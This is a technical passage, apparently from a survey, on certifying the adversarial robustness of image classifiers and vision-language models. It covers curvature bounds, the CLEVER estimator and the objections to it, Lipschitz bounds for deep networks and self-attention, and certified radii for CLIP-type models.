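The first term accounts for the curvature of the inner function, which the outer function can magnify. The second accounts for the curvature of the outer function, and it contains L_u twice because the inner function stretches both the change in the input and the resulting derivative.

Applying the rule layer by layer shows why the bound grows with depth. If every layer has K = 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, the bounds for one to four layers are 1, 6, 28 and 120, compared with 1, 2, 3 and 4 if the Lipschitz constant is 1. Entesari and colleagues build one of their networks from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which reduces the curvature bound to a sum over layers.

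The rule works for residual networks, in which a layer's input is added to its output, and for convolutional layers, which apply one small filter across the whole image. Convolutional layers need special treatment because their full matrices can be enormous. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives an example that is 802,816 by 150,528. The paper computes a bound on the layer's norm from each of four small rearrangements of the filter and uses the lowest. On a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, this bound was at most about 1.6 times the exact norm in every layer but the first. These errors multiply across layers. If the bound for each of ten layers were 1.5 times too large, the product of the bounds would be 58 times too large and its square more than 3,000 times.

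The second improvement in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* is to use an anchored Lipschitz constant for K. An ordinary Lipschitz constant takes the worst case over every pair of points, while an anchored one fixes one point and takes the worst case over the other. This is enough here because the derivation above compares ∇g(x + tδ) only with ∇g(x), so one of the two points is always the image. For the activation tanh, the global constant is 1, but the constant anchored at x = 2 is below 0.582, because no line from that point to another point on the curve is steeper. The other point can lie anywhere, so the certificate does not need to restrict it to a ball. Anchoring clearly reduced both the Lipschitz and the curvature bounds, averaged over the MNIST test images, for networks of various depths.

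### Results on CIFAR-10

Entesari and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with a curvature penalty and compared them with two Lipschitz methods. CRM trains a network to have large Lipschitz-based radii, and SLL builds residual layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 are L2 distances of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

| Network | Method | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | At 0.28 | At 0.42 |
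|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 convolutional, 2 fully connected layers | CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| | Curvature | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| 6 fully connected layers | CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| | Curvature | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
| 3 convolutional, 1 fully connected layer, Lipschitz constant 1 | SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| | SLL and curvature | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

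The curvature method has the higher certified accuracy in every pair, but in the last pair its ordinary accuracy is four points lower. In the first pair, the same architecture reached 79.95% accuracy with standard training, so both methods sacrifice much ordinary accuracy to obtain a certificate.

These comparisons mix the effect of the certificate with the effect of training, since each method trains its own network. An additional test in the paper computes both certificates for one fully connected network trained with a curvature penalty. The condition for the curvature certificate to have an advantage held for all test images, so its radius was never the smaller one. However, the network had been trained to meet this condition.

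A bound on the curvature can also show that an attack exists. If the attacker moves straight down the gradient, the margin after a distance r is at most g − Gr + Kr²/2, which reaches zero if G² ≥ 2Kg. For g = 0.6, G = 0.5 and K = 0.2, it reaches zero at r = 2.0, while the certified radius is 1.0, so the size of the minimum adversarial perturbation must lie between 1.0 and 2.0. With K = 1, the condition fails and this argument gives no upper bound.

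For a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 56.19% accuracy, these attack certificates covered 645 of the 10,000 test images at a distance of 36/255 or less. The network therefore classifies at most 49.74% of images correctly under every perturbation up to that size, and the certified accuracy of 47.16% is the lower limit. Entesari and colleagues give this range as their result, but an ordinary gradient attack in the same experiment gave a tighter upper limit, leaving only 48.46% of images correctly classified.

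### Low-curvature training without a certificate

Curvature can be reduced without computing K for the whole network. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, first change how they measure it. Multiplying a function by 10 makes its Hessian ten times larger, though its graph is no more curved relative to its slope. They therefore divide the norm of the Hessian by the norm of the gradient (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). The certificate permits a similar rescaling. With D = g/G, the distance at which a linear margin would vanish, and κ = K/G, the radius becomes

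r = (−1 + √(1 + 2κD)) / κ.

A network can thus have a large K and still a good certificate, provided that its slope and margin are large in proportion.

Srinivas and colleagues bound the normalized curvature of a network by the curvatures and slopes of its layers, and then change the layers. In place of ReLU they use a shifted softplus,

(1/β)·log((1 + e^(βx))/2),

where training can adjust β. A large β makes it nearly identical to ReLU. As β approaches zero it becomes the straight line x/2. Ordinary softplus has no such limit, because its value at zero is log 2/β and grows without bound. The linear and convolutional layers have a norm of exactly 1. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, gets an adjustable upper limit γ on its Lipschitz constant. (This γ is unrelated to Singla and Feizi's penalty weight.) The training loss then includes a penalty on the sum of the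 β values and on the sum of the logarithms of the γ values. Penalizing the proven bound itself worked badly in principle, since it contains a product of the γ values that grows exponentially with depth.

They report lower curvature, more stable gradients and better resistance to attacks, with no loss of accuracy. Resistance to attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate, but this training takes much less computation than adversarial training.

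### The size of the certified networks

Singla and Feizi, like Entesari and colleagues, certified only small image classifiers. The largest is Singla and Feizi's four-layer CIFAR-10 network, which has about 5.3 million weights by a count of its layers. With the curvature penalty, its accuracy was 48.28% and its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 21.07%. The largest network of Entesari and colleagues has about 4 million parameters and takes images of 32 by 32 pixels. By contrast, CLIP usually takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, and generative VLMs such as LLaVA have billions of parameters.

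Neither paper certifies a VLM of either type. Size and architecture are both obstacles. Most current VLMs rely on self-attention, in which a layer computes from its own input how strongly each part of that input should influence the others. Srinivas and colleagues do not analyze self-attention. The composition rule applies to any sequence of smooth functions, so it could include self-attention, but only if each attention layer had a proven Lipschitz constant and a proven K over all the inputs it can receive.

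## Estimating the Lipschitz constant by sampling gradients

A network may be too large for a useful proven Lipschitz constant, but calculating its gradient at any one image still takes little compute. CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) calculates the gradient at many random points near the image and extrapolates from them to estimate the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. In 2018 Weng and colleagues applied it to classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At the time, useful proven bounds existed only for networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

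### The algorithm

The algorithm takes an image x, a rival class and the radius R of a ball around the image. As before, g is the margin between the predicted class and the rival.

1. Draw N_s points uniformly at random from the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of g at each point and record its norm (L2 for L2 perturbations, L1 for L-infinity ones).
3. Keep only the largest of these norms.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are N_b such maxima.
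5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper endpoint a as the local Lipschitz constant.
6. Report g(x)/a or R, whichever is smaller.

If the attacker will accept any wrong class, the procedure runs for every rival class and returns the lowest score. Weng and colleagues used R = 5, N_s = 1,024 and N_b = 500, which requires 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class.

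The largest gradient in a sample can't exceed the true maximum and usually falls short of it, hence the extrapolation in step 5. Under a reverse Weibull distribution, the probability that a batch maximum is at most y is

exp(−((a − y)/b)^s) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a,

where b sets the spread and s the shape. Suppose the batch maxima lie between 1.6 and 1.9 and thin out towards the top. The fitted endpoint might be 2.0, and a margin of 0.6 would then give a score of 0.3.

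The choice of distribution rests on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem from extreme value theory. By this theorem, if the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws approaches a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull family because its distributions have a finite upper endpoint and the gradient norms of a Lipschitz function are bounded. But a finite endpoint doesn't guarantee that the limit is reverse Weibull, or that a limit exists. Their appendix gives the counterexample of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Its gradient norm takes only finitely many values, so the largest value has a positive probability. The maximum of a large sample then equals that value, and the theorem does not apply.

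The fit is therefore an empirical model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a sample with a proposed distribution, failed to reject it for at least 98% of images on every network but one. The test supports the model for the sampled gradients, but it can't detect a steep region that no sample reached.

Computing a batch of 1,024 gradients took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3 on one graphics card of the time. At that speed, 500 batches take about 24 and 74 minutes for each image and rival class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score. This agreement is only weak evidence that the score is accurate, because larger samples can still miss the same small region where gradients are large.

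### Comparison with attacks

Weng and colleagues tested 11 networks. For each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used a network with one hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two defended versions of the convolutional network. One version used defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own output probabilities, and the other used bounded ReLU, which caps each unit's output. The other three networks were ImageNet classifiers. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that causes a misclassification, succeeded on every image.

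The table gives average L2 distances for a randomly chosen target class.

| Network | CW attack | CLEVER | Images with CLEVER above CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.005 | 1.227 | not reported |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.372 | 0.146 | not reported |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |

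A score that exceeds the attack's distance is wrong as a lower bound. For Inception-v3, this happened on 25% of images when the target was the least likely class and on 15% when it was the runner-up. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small. In the L-infinity norm, this never happened on the ImageNet networks, where the scores were far below the attack distances.

These percentages include only the errors that the attack exposed. A score below the attack's distance may still exceed the true minimum, so an attack stronger than those of 2018 could raise the percentages but not lower them.

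The results for bounded ReLU on MNIST are a reason not to rank defences by the score. The defence doubled the average score, which Weng and colleagues took as a sign of greater resilience, but the CW attack succeeded with slightly smaller perturbations with the defence than without it. The average score also exceeded the average attack distance for all three kinds of target.

CLEVER also failed on some of the simplest networks. When the target was the runner-up class, the one-hidden-layer CIFAR-10 network had an average score of 0.599, but the attack succeeded with a distortion of 0.262. Hein and Andriushchenko had already derived a proven bound for this type of network.

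Sampling gradients was still a clear improvement on Wood and Zhang's 1996 method, which estimated Lipschitz constants from the slopes between pairs of sampled points. In hundreds of dimensions, the line between two random points is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope along it is usually far too small. For the MNIST convolutional network, the older method gave an average radius of 9.6 (before the cap at R), nearly five times the distance at which the attack succeeded.

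### What the samples miss

The probability that a random point lands in a steep region equals that region's share of the ball's volume. If the share is one in ten million, there is about a 95% probability that 512,000 samples all miss the region. An attacker who follows the gradient may still reach it easily.

High dimension makes this worse. The share of a d-dimensional L2 ball of radius R that lies within distance s of its centre is (s/R)^d. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so with R = 5 only about 4 in 10¹⁴ of the volume lies within 4.95 of the image. Practically every sample is then between 4.95 and 5 away, whereas the average L2 scores on CIFAR-10 were all below 1. The samples therefore provide almost no direct information about the region that the score is supposed to certify. With a smaller R, the samples would be closer to the image but would still concentrate near the surface of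 the ball.

In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) measured the resulting error on small networks. They computed exact constants with mixed-integer programming, which can take exponential time, and compared several estimators with them. On networks with 60 hidden units that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, CLEVER's estimate was on average 36.97% too low. An error of that size makes the radius 59% too large. On networks trained on synthetic data, the estimate was 28.45% too high, which only shrinks the radius.

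The extrapolation helped only a little on the digits. Taking the largest gradient over randomly chosen points, without fitting a distribution, gave a constant 41.96% too low. CLEVER had the smallest average error of the inexact methods in both tests, but a user can't know in advance whether it will overestimate the constant, which is safe, or underestimate it.

### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow objected in 2018 that gradient masking makes CLEVER fail, just as it makes many attacks fail. Gradient masking, whether by design or by accident, makes a model's gradients useless for finding adversarial examples. Attacks that rely on gradients then fail, even though the model may be as fragile as before.

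Goodfellow's main example places a staircase function, h(x) = ⌈cx⌉/c with c levels per unit, in front of a fragile network. As with the pixel rounding discussed earlier, the gradient is zero between the jumps. Random samples almost surely miss the jumps, so CLEVER returns the largest possible score, R. The theorem behind CLEVER excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. The new function has a finite Lipschitz constant, but samples are less likely to land on a ramp as the ramps get narrower.

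The ramps must be extremely narrow for this counterexample to work on images. In Goodfellow's illustration, they take up one fifth of each step. At a random point near an MNIST image, about 157 of the 784 pixels would be on a ramp, and CLEVER would record steep gradients. For 512,000 samples of 784 pixels each to miss the ramps, the ramps would have to cover well under one part in 400 million of each step. If the staircase is applied to a single number inside the network, the ramps can be wider, but they must still cover well under one part in 512,000. The counterexample is artificial but valid, and it satisfies every assumption of the theorem.

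Goodfellow also gave an example that can arise by accident. A sigmoid unit with large incoming weights is steep near its threshold and almost flat elsewhere. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of 20 rounds to 1, so the computed slope, s(1 − s) for an output s, is exactly zero. If the samples fall only on the flat parts, the unit appears constant. CLEVER gives no warning then, so a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the model is robust or its gradients have vanished.

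His broadest argument was that rounding makes every non-constant function on a computer discontinuous, so CLEVER's conditions never hold in practice. This argument is too general, because it would apply equally to any certificate derived with real numbers and computed with rounded ones.

### The reply

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues answered that they compute gradients of the logits, so these gradients are not affected by saturation in the final layer that turns logits into probabilities. This answers the objection for the output layer, but Goodfellow had written about sigmoid units within the network. Weng and colleagues also argued that many widely scattered samples are likely to escape a small area where the gradients are masked. That helps if the masking is local, but the staircase masks gradients everywhere.

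For the staircase they adopted backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from research on attacks. The network receives the rounded image as usual, but the gradient calculation treats the rounding step as if it had left the image unchanged. They tested it on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with two input transformations:

| Target class | No transformation | Colour depth cut from 8 to 3 bits | JPEG compression |
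|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

Reducing the colour depth would have raised the scores to the cap if BPDA had not been used. Instead, the scores fell by 19% to 28%, so the transformations no longer created a false appearance of robustness.

These scores measure the robustness of the network without the input transformation, which Weng and colleagues call intrinsic robustness. They are not lower bounds for the whole system, even if the estimated constant is exact. For example, reducing the colour depth to 3 bits turns a brightness of 31 into 0 but leaves 32 unchanged. Raising a pixel from 31 to 32 therefore changes the network's input by 32 steps, so a perturbation much smaller than the score may far exceed it after rounding.

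BPDA also requires someone to know which component masks the gradients. Weng and colleagues accept this condition because they intend CLEVER for designers with full access to their own network, who can deal with a rounding step they know about. In their reply, they do not mention the ramp version, in which gradient computation works correctly but returns zeros, or answer Goodfellow's more general point that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. They write that their results "remedy the concerns", which is true for known input transformations but not for masking that nobody has noticed.

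### Second-order CLEVER

In the same paper, Weng and colleagues apply the sampling method to the curvature certificate, where only the curvature bound K is hard to compute. They estimate K by sampling points in the ball, computing the Hessian's norm at each and fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima. They compute each norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until the stretching factor settles. Stopping too early gives too low a norm, which is a second source of underestimation.

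They compared both scores on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with tanh activations, using 20,000 points for each estimate. The figures are for L2.

| Target class | First-order score | Second-order score | CW attack | Images with larger second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.310 | 46% |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.264 | 24% |
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.101 | 82% |

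The second-order score did best when the target was the runner-up, the class with the smallest margin. This fits the earlier condition under which the curvature certificate gives the larger radius, since a small margin makes that condition easier to satisfy. On images where the second-order score was larger, the average difference was 44% to 68%, depending on the target.

If the constants were proven, one could compute both radii and keep the larger. Doing this with estimated constants is risky, because the larger score may come from the constant that sampling underestimated more. The similarity of the two averages doesn't independently confirm the estimates either, since both methods would miss a small region of large gradients in the same way.

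### Later assessments

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sided with Goodfellow and wrote that CLEVER has "a soundness problem", but still listed it among approaches with statistical guarantees, which hold with a stated probability. That classification overstates what CLEVER provides, because CLEVER attaches no confidence level to its result.

Luo and colleagues reach a similar judgment in their 2026 review. They describe methods such as CLEVER as scalable and often tight in practice, but say that these methods "do not provide formal certificates". Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), incorporates the review and repeats this judgment in the same words, so the two count as one opinion. The results of Jordan and Dimakis support both parts of that opinion.

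CLEVER is still easy to run with the software library by Nicolae and colleagues, which provides clever_t for one target class and clever_u for any wrong class. The documentation calls the score an estimate, but also says that no smaller perturbation reaches the target class, which only a proven bound could ensure.

### CLEVER and vision-language models

The networks in both CLEVER papers were image classifiers. The same algorithm would apply unchanged to a CLIP-type model, because the margin between two captions is a differentiable function of the pixels, but the result would still be an estimate with the same weaknesses.

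CLEVER is harder to apply to generative models. If the model always picks the most probable next token, a tiny change to the image usually leaves the whole reply unchanged, so the judge's probability doesn't change either. That probability is constant over patches of image space and jumps between them, much like Goodfellow's staircase. Nearly every sampled gradient would be zero, and CLEVER would return R however fragile the model was. One could instead use the model's probability of writing a particular harmful reply, which varies smoothly with the pixels if the network is smooth. But the score would cover only that reply, and an attacker could succeed with a different one.

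## Proven Lipschitz bounds for trained networks and how loose they are

Unlike a sampled estimate, a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can't make a certificate invalid. For large trained networks, however, the proven bound can be tens of orders of magnitude larger than any observed slope, which shrinks the certified radius by the same factor.

### Multiplying the layer norms

When the output of one function is the input of another, the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants. The constant of a linear layer with weight matrix W is its spectral norm ‖W‖₂, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. ReLU and most other activations never enlarge a difference. A network with k layers therefore satisfies

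L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_k‖₂.

If 24 layers each have norm 2, the bound is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. A margin of 1 then certifies a radius of 6 × 10⁻⁸, while a single step on the 256-level brightness scale is about 65,000 times larger. If each layer instead has norm 1.1, the bound is 9.8 and the radius is 0.10, so small differences in the norms change the bound greatly.

Residual networks have the same problem. A residual block adds its input to the output of its inner layers, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus the constant of those layers. With 24 blocks whose inner layers have a constant of 1, the bound is again 2²⁴. Luo and colleagues generalize this to any network without loops by multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding up the products. They also give a version that cuts the network wherever all paths meet and multiplies the constants of the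 pieces. This version is easier to compute. They call it significantly tighter, but it gives the same bound unless some piece has a smaller constant than the path rule gives.

The product of the layers' norms is a loose bound because each layer stretches some directions more than others. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 2, but together they leave every vector unchanged. A network of twelve such pairs has a true Lipschitz constant of 1, while the product of its norms is about 17 million. Placing ReLU between the layers doesn't change either number.

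Power iteration, the usual method for computing the individual norms, underestimates a norm if it stops early, so the product would no longer be a proven bound. Luo and colleagues describe the power iteration result as an upper-bound estimate, but by their own formula it can never exceed the true norm. The convolution bound of Singla and Feizi avoids this problem because it never falls below the exact norm.

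### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard. No known algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Jordan and Dimakis later showed that even approximating the constant is hard under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about computation.

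The exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The network's gradient depends on which hidden units are on, and 60 units have 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, on-off combinations. The Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm among the combinations that some input can produce.

These hardness results concern the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis also computed exact Lipschitz constants for small networks, and the hardness results don't rule out upper bounds much tighter than the product of norms.

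### Bounds that account for several layers at once

Virmaux and Scaman also proposed SeqLip, a tighter bound that accounts for how well consecutive layers align. It compares the direction in which one layer's output is largest with the direction that the next layer stretches most. An activation with slopes between 0 and 1 can change this alignment by shrinking some coordinates, so SeqLip uses the slopes that give the largest bound. With those slopes, the overlap between two independent random directions in high dimension is close to 1/π, which suggests dividing the product of the layers' spectral norms by about 3 at each transition between layers.

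Luo and colleagues caution that the directions in trained networks aren't independent. The gain also depends on each layer's second-largest singular value. By the formula in their review, the correction factor is 0.54 if that value is 10% of the largest in both layers. At 50%, the factor is 1.12, so the plain product is the better bound.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, treats all the layers together. Take two inputs that differ by Δx, and let Δz and Δh be the resulting differences before and after the ReLU units of a hidden layer. ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so for every unit i,

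Δhᵢ · (Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0.

Let W₁ be the output layer's weight matrix. The goal is the smallest t for which the squared output difference ‖W₁Δh‖² is at most t‖Δx‖². It is enough to find weights λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

‖W₁Δh‖² − t‖Δx‖² + 2·Σ λᵢ·Δhᵢ·(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≤ 0

for all Δx and Δh. The sum can't be negative, so the first two terms together can't be positive. The left-hand side is a quadratic expression, and the condition is equivalent to a certain matrix having no positive eigenvalue. Minimizing t under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a type of problem that standard solvers can handle, and √t is the bound on the Lipschitz constant.

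Two functions of a single variable, each with two ReLU units, show what this method can and can't detect:

| Function | True constant | Product of norms | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the first function, the slopes of the two units have opposite signs and partly cancel, and LipSDP accounts for this. The second function is x. Its units are never on at the same time, but the inequality for each unit does not involve the other, so the program has to allow for both being on.

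The matrix in the program has a row for every input value and every hidden unit. The convolutional layer mentioned earlier, with its 802,816 by 150,528 weight matrix, would by itself produce 953,344 rows and about 900 billion entries. Most entries are zero because only neighbouring layers share nonzero blocks, and a solver can exploit this. Even so, Luo and colleagues rate LipSDP and the exact integer method of Jordan and Dimakis as requiring considerably more computation than the other approaches.

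### Bounds that hold near one image

A local Lipschitz constant can be much smaller than the global one because many ReLU units can't switch within a small ball around the image. Fast-Lip (Weng et al., 2018) uses this fact. It first calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's input for all images in the ball, which show whether the unit is always on, always off or possibly either. It then calculates lower and upper bounds on the output's derivative with respect to each pixel.

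With one hidden layer, each unit that is on contributes the product of its incoming and outgoing weights to that derivative. Suppose the products are 2 for a unit that is always on, 3 for one that is always off, and −1.5 and 0.5 for two that may be either. The derivative then lies between 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. If all four units could switch, it could be anywhere from −1.5 to 5.5. (Luo and colleagues print the formula without absolute values on the right-hand side, so it would fail for large negative derivatives.)

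The method combines the largest absolute derivative for each pixel into one norm. This norm is a valid bound, but it is loose if the derivatives for different pixels reach their maximum at different points of the ball. The method needs only matrix products and comparisons, so it can handle much larger networks than a semidefinite program can.

Depth also limits the local bound. Suppose a unit adds up 100 inputs with weights of size 0.5, and each input is uncertain by ±0.01. The sum is uncertain by up to ±0.5. If 100 such units feed a unit in the next layer with weights of the same size, that unit's sum is uncertain by up to ±25. Almost any unit could then be on or off, so the local bound is hardly tighter than one that allows every on/off combination.

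### How large the gap is in practice

*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) computes upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants of trained networks. The upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. The lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm at any training image, since no valid Lipschitz constant can be smaller than that.

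The gap was modest in their smallest test, which used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units (about 10,700 parameters) trained to separate three classes of points in the plane. The lower bound from the 45 training points was 135.8, and the upper bound was 389.1. Because the input had only two dimensions, they could also search the whole area with a million points. The upper bound was about 2.7 times the steepest slope they found, 144.2.

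For ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier with about 26 million parameters, the upper and lower bounds were up to roughly 40 orders of magnitude apart. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training, and training widened the gap. The growth rates that Khromov and Singh fitted to the last third of training imply that the upper bound rose about 19-fold between epochs 60 and 90, while the lower bound rose about 22%.

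They argue that the true constant is close to the lower bound, at least near realistic images. For the smaller ResNet18, with about 12 million parameters, the estimate rose from 220 with 50,000 images to 249 with 200,000, and their percentages imply about 279 for the full training set. Averaging pairs of the 1,000 images with the steepest gradients raised the gradient norms overall, but by less than a factor of 2. Adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 images made little difference. The largest norm rose from 634 to 658 in one small network and fell from 148 to 140 in another.

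This is good evidence that the product is far too large for such networks, but it doesn't provide a constant for a certificate. The attack they used looks for images with a high loss, which need not be where the gradient is steepest. The dense search was possible only because the example had two dimensions, and the earlier results on CLEVER show that samples easily miss a steep region in thousands of dimensions. Even the lower bound takes a lot of compute for large networks. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing it over all of ImageNet takes almost as much compute as training ResNet50 once.

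The lower bound limits the radius that any global certificate can prove, whatever method produces the constant. If the constant of ResNet18's score vector is at least 279, the certified radius for an input with a margin of 10 can't exceed 10/(√2 × 279), or about 0.025. This radius is in normalized pixel values. ImageNet normalization usually divides by about 0.225, so the limit is about 0.006 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Certifying a larger radius at the same margin would require a local constant.

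Khromov and Singh give only a lower bound for a vision transformer with 12 layers and about 22 million parameters. The product rule gives no finite upper bound for this model because self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

### Why self-attention has no global constant

A vision transformer divides the image into patches and represents each as a vector, called a token. Let X be the matrix with one token per row. A self-attention layer replaces every token by a weighted average of all tokens, passed through a matrix W_V:

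P = softmax(X·A·Xᵀ), output = P·X·W_V.

The learned matrix A determines how strongly each token attends to the others. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The problem, as Delattre and Cao explain, is that the scores are quadratic in X, so doubling the token vectors quadruples the scores.

Three scalar tokens, x₁, c and −c, are enough to show this when A and W_V both equal 1. At x₁ = 0, the first token's attention weights are all 1/3, and the slope of its output with respect to x₁ is (1 + 2c²)/3. The slope is 1 for c = 1, about 67 for c = 10, and about 6,667 for c = 100. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

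Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that dot-product self-attention isn't globally Lipschitz. Luo and colleagues explain this result by pointing out that known upper bounds grow with the size of the input, but that doesn't prove it, since the bounds might just be loose. The example above is better support because the slope itself grows.

### Bounded inputs

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded. Pixel values have limits, and most transformers apply layer normalization before attention, which rescales each token to roughly a fixed length. But layer normalization can itself have a large slope. It divides by √(variance + ε), so when a token's entries are almost equal, the slope can reach 1/√ε, or about 316 if ε is 0.00001.

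Castin and colleagues derived a bound in 2024 for N tokens whose lengths are all at most R:

L ≤ √3 · ‖W_V‖₂ · √(‖A‖₂² · R⁴ · (4N + 1) + N).

For large N, the bound grows like √N. With N = 196, the number of 16-by-16 patches in a 224-by-224-pixel image, and the invented values R = 10, ‖A‖₂ = 0.1 and ‖W_V‖₂ = 1, the formula above gives a bound of 486 for a single attention head. A bound from the same year by Hu and colleagues contains the factor N(N + 1) and would be more than 700 million if every token had length 10.

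A value of 486 is still far too large to multiply across a deep network. For 24 layers, the product is about 10⁶⁴, even without counting the other parts of each layer. Most layers also have several heads, which increases the bound further.

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, use more information about the particular input, namely the attention weights P. They bound the norm of the Jacobian at X by

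‖W_V‖₂ · (‖P‖₂ + 2 · ‖X‖₂² · ‖A‖₂ · s),

where s is the largest norm of the softmax Jacobian over the rows of P. If the two largest weights in a row are p₁ and p₂, that row's norm is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). On ViT-L, a large vision transformer, this estimate was on average 3.5% above the true norm. An earlier formula was 85% too high, and using p₁ alone was too high by a factor of about 21.

The norm is small if the weights are spread evenly or concentrated on one token, and largest, at 1/2, if two tokens share the attention equally. With the same invented values as before and ‖X‖₂² = 5,000, the bound changes as follows:

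| Attention weights in each row | s | Bound of Yudin and colleagues | Bound of Castin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all 196 tokens | 0.005 | 6 | 486 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.02 | up to 34 | 486 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | up to 514 | 486 |

Because s is a maximum, a single row with evenly divided attention is enough to make the bound large. Yudin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can grow faster with N than Castin and colleagues' bound, but report that it is tighter in practice on several vision models. They also used their bound as a training penalty, which reduced the whole model's Jacobian norm and improved its resistance to attacks.

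The bound holds only at the given X, but a certificate needs a bound that holds over the entire ball. In the three-token example with c = 10, the slope at x₁ = 1 is 0.009 because nearly all the attention is on one token, but at x₁ = 0 it is 67. Yudin and colleagues note that continuity extends their bound to some neighbourhood of X, but they don't say how large that neighbourhood is or how much the bound grows within it. Luo and colleagues restate the result as a bound on the Lipschitz constant of an attention head, which hides the fact that it holds only at a given X.

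Older analyses loosened their bounds further by taking the Lipschitz constant of softmax to be 1. Both groups prove that it is exactly 1/2. In a product over 24 attention layers, overestimating by a factor of 2 per layer could make the bound up to 17 million times too large.

### From caption scores to a radius for CLIP-type models

For a CLIP-type model, only the image encoder is difficult. As before, the image vector z(x) and the caption vectors, here t_c for the chosen caption and t_j for a rival, have length 1. Without the fixed scale α, the margin is the cosine gap

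g(x) = ⟨z(x), t_c − t_j⟩.

If L is a Lipschitz constant of z, a perturbation δ moves the image vector by at most L‖δ‖₂. The gap then falls by at most L‖δ‖₂ · ‖t_c − t_j‖₂, so the certified radius is

r = g(x) / (L · ‖t_c − t_j‖₂).

With a hypothetical gap of 0.05 and captions 0.5 apart, the radius is 0.1/L, which is 0.1 for L = 1 and 0.001 for L = 100. If there are several rivals, the smallest of their radii applies. The rival with the most similar caption doesn't necessarily have the smallest radius, since a gap of 0.01 with captions 0.1 apart also gives 0.1/L.

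The gap can't exceed the distance between the caption embeddings, because z(x) has length 1. The formula therefore gives every image a certified radius of at most 1/L, however confident the model is.

Scaling the image vector to length 1 is a further obstacle to finding L. Near zero, a tiny change in the unscaled vector u(x) can reverse the direction of z(x), so the scaling step has no global Lipschitz constant. The certificate can avoid this step. Dividing every score by the same positive length doesn't change which caption wins, so one can use the margin ⟨u(x), t_c − t_j⟩ and the constant L_u of the unscaled encoder instead. The radius becomes

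r = ‖u(x)‖₂ · g(x) / (L_u · ‖t_c − t_j‖₂).

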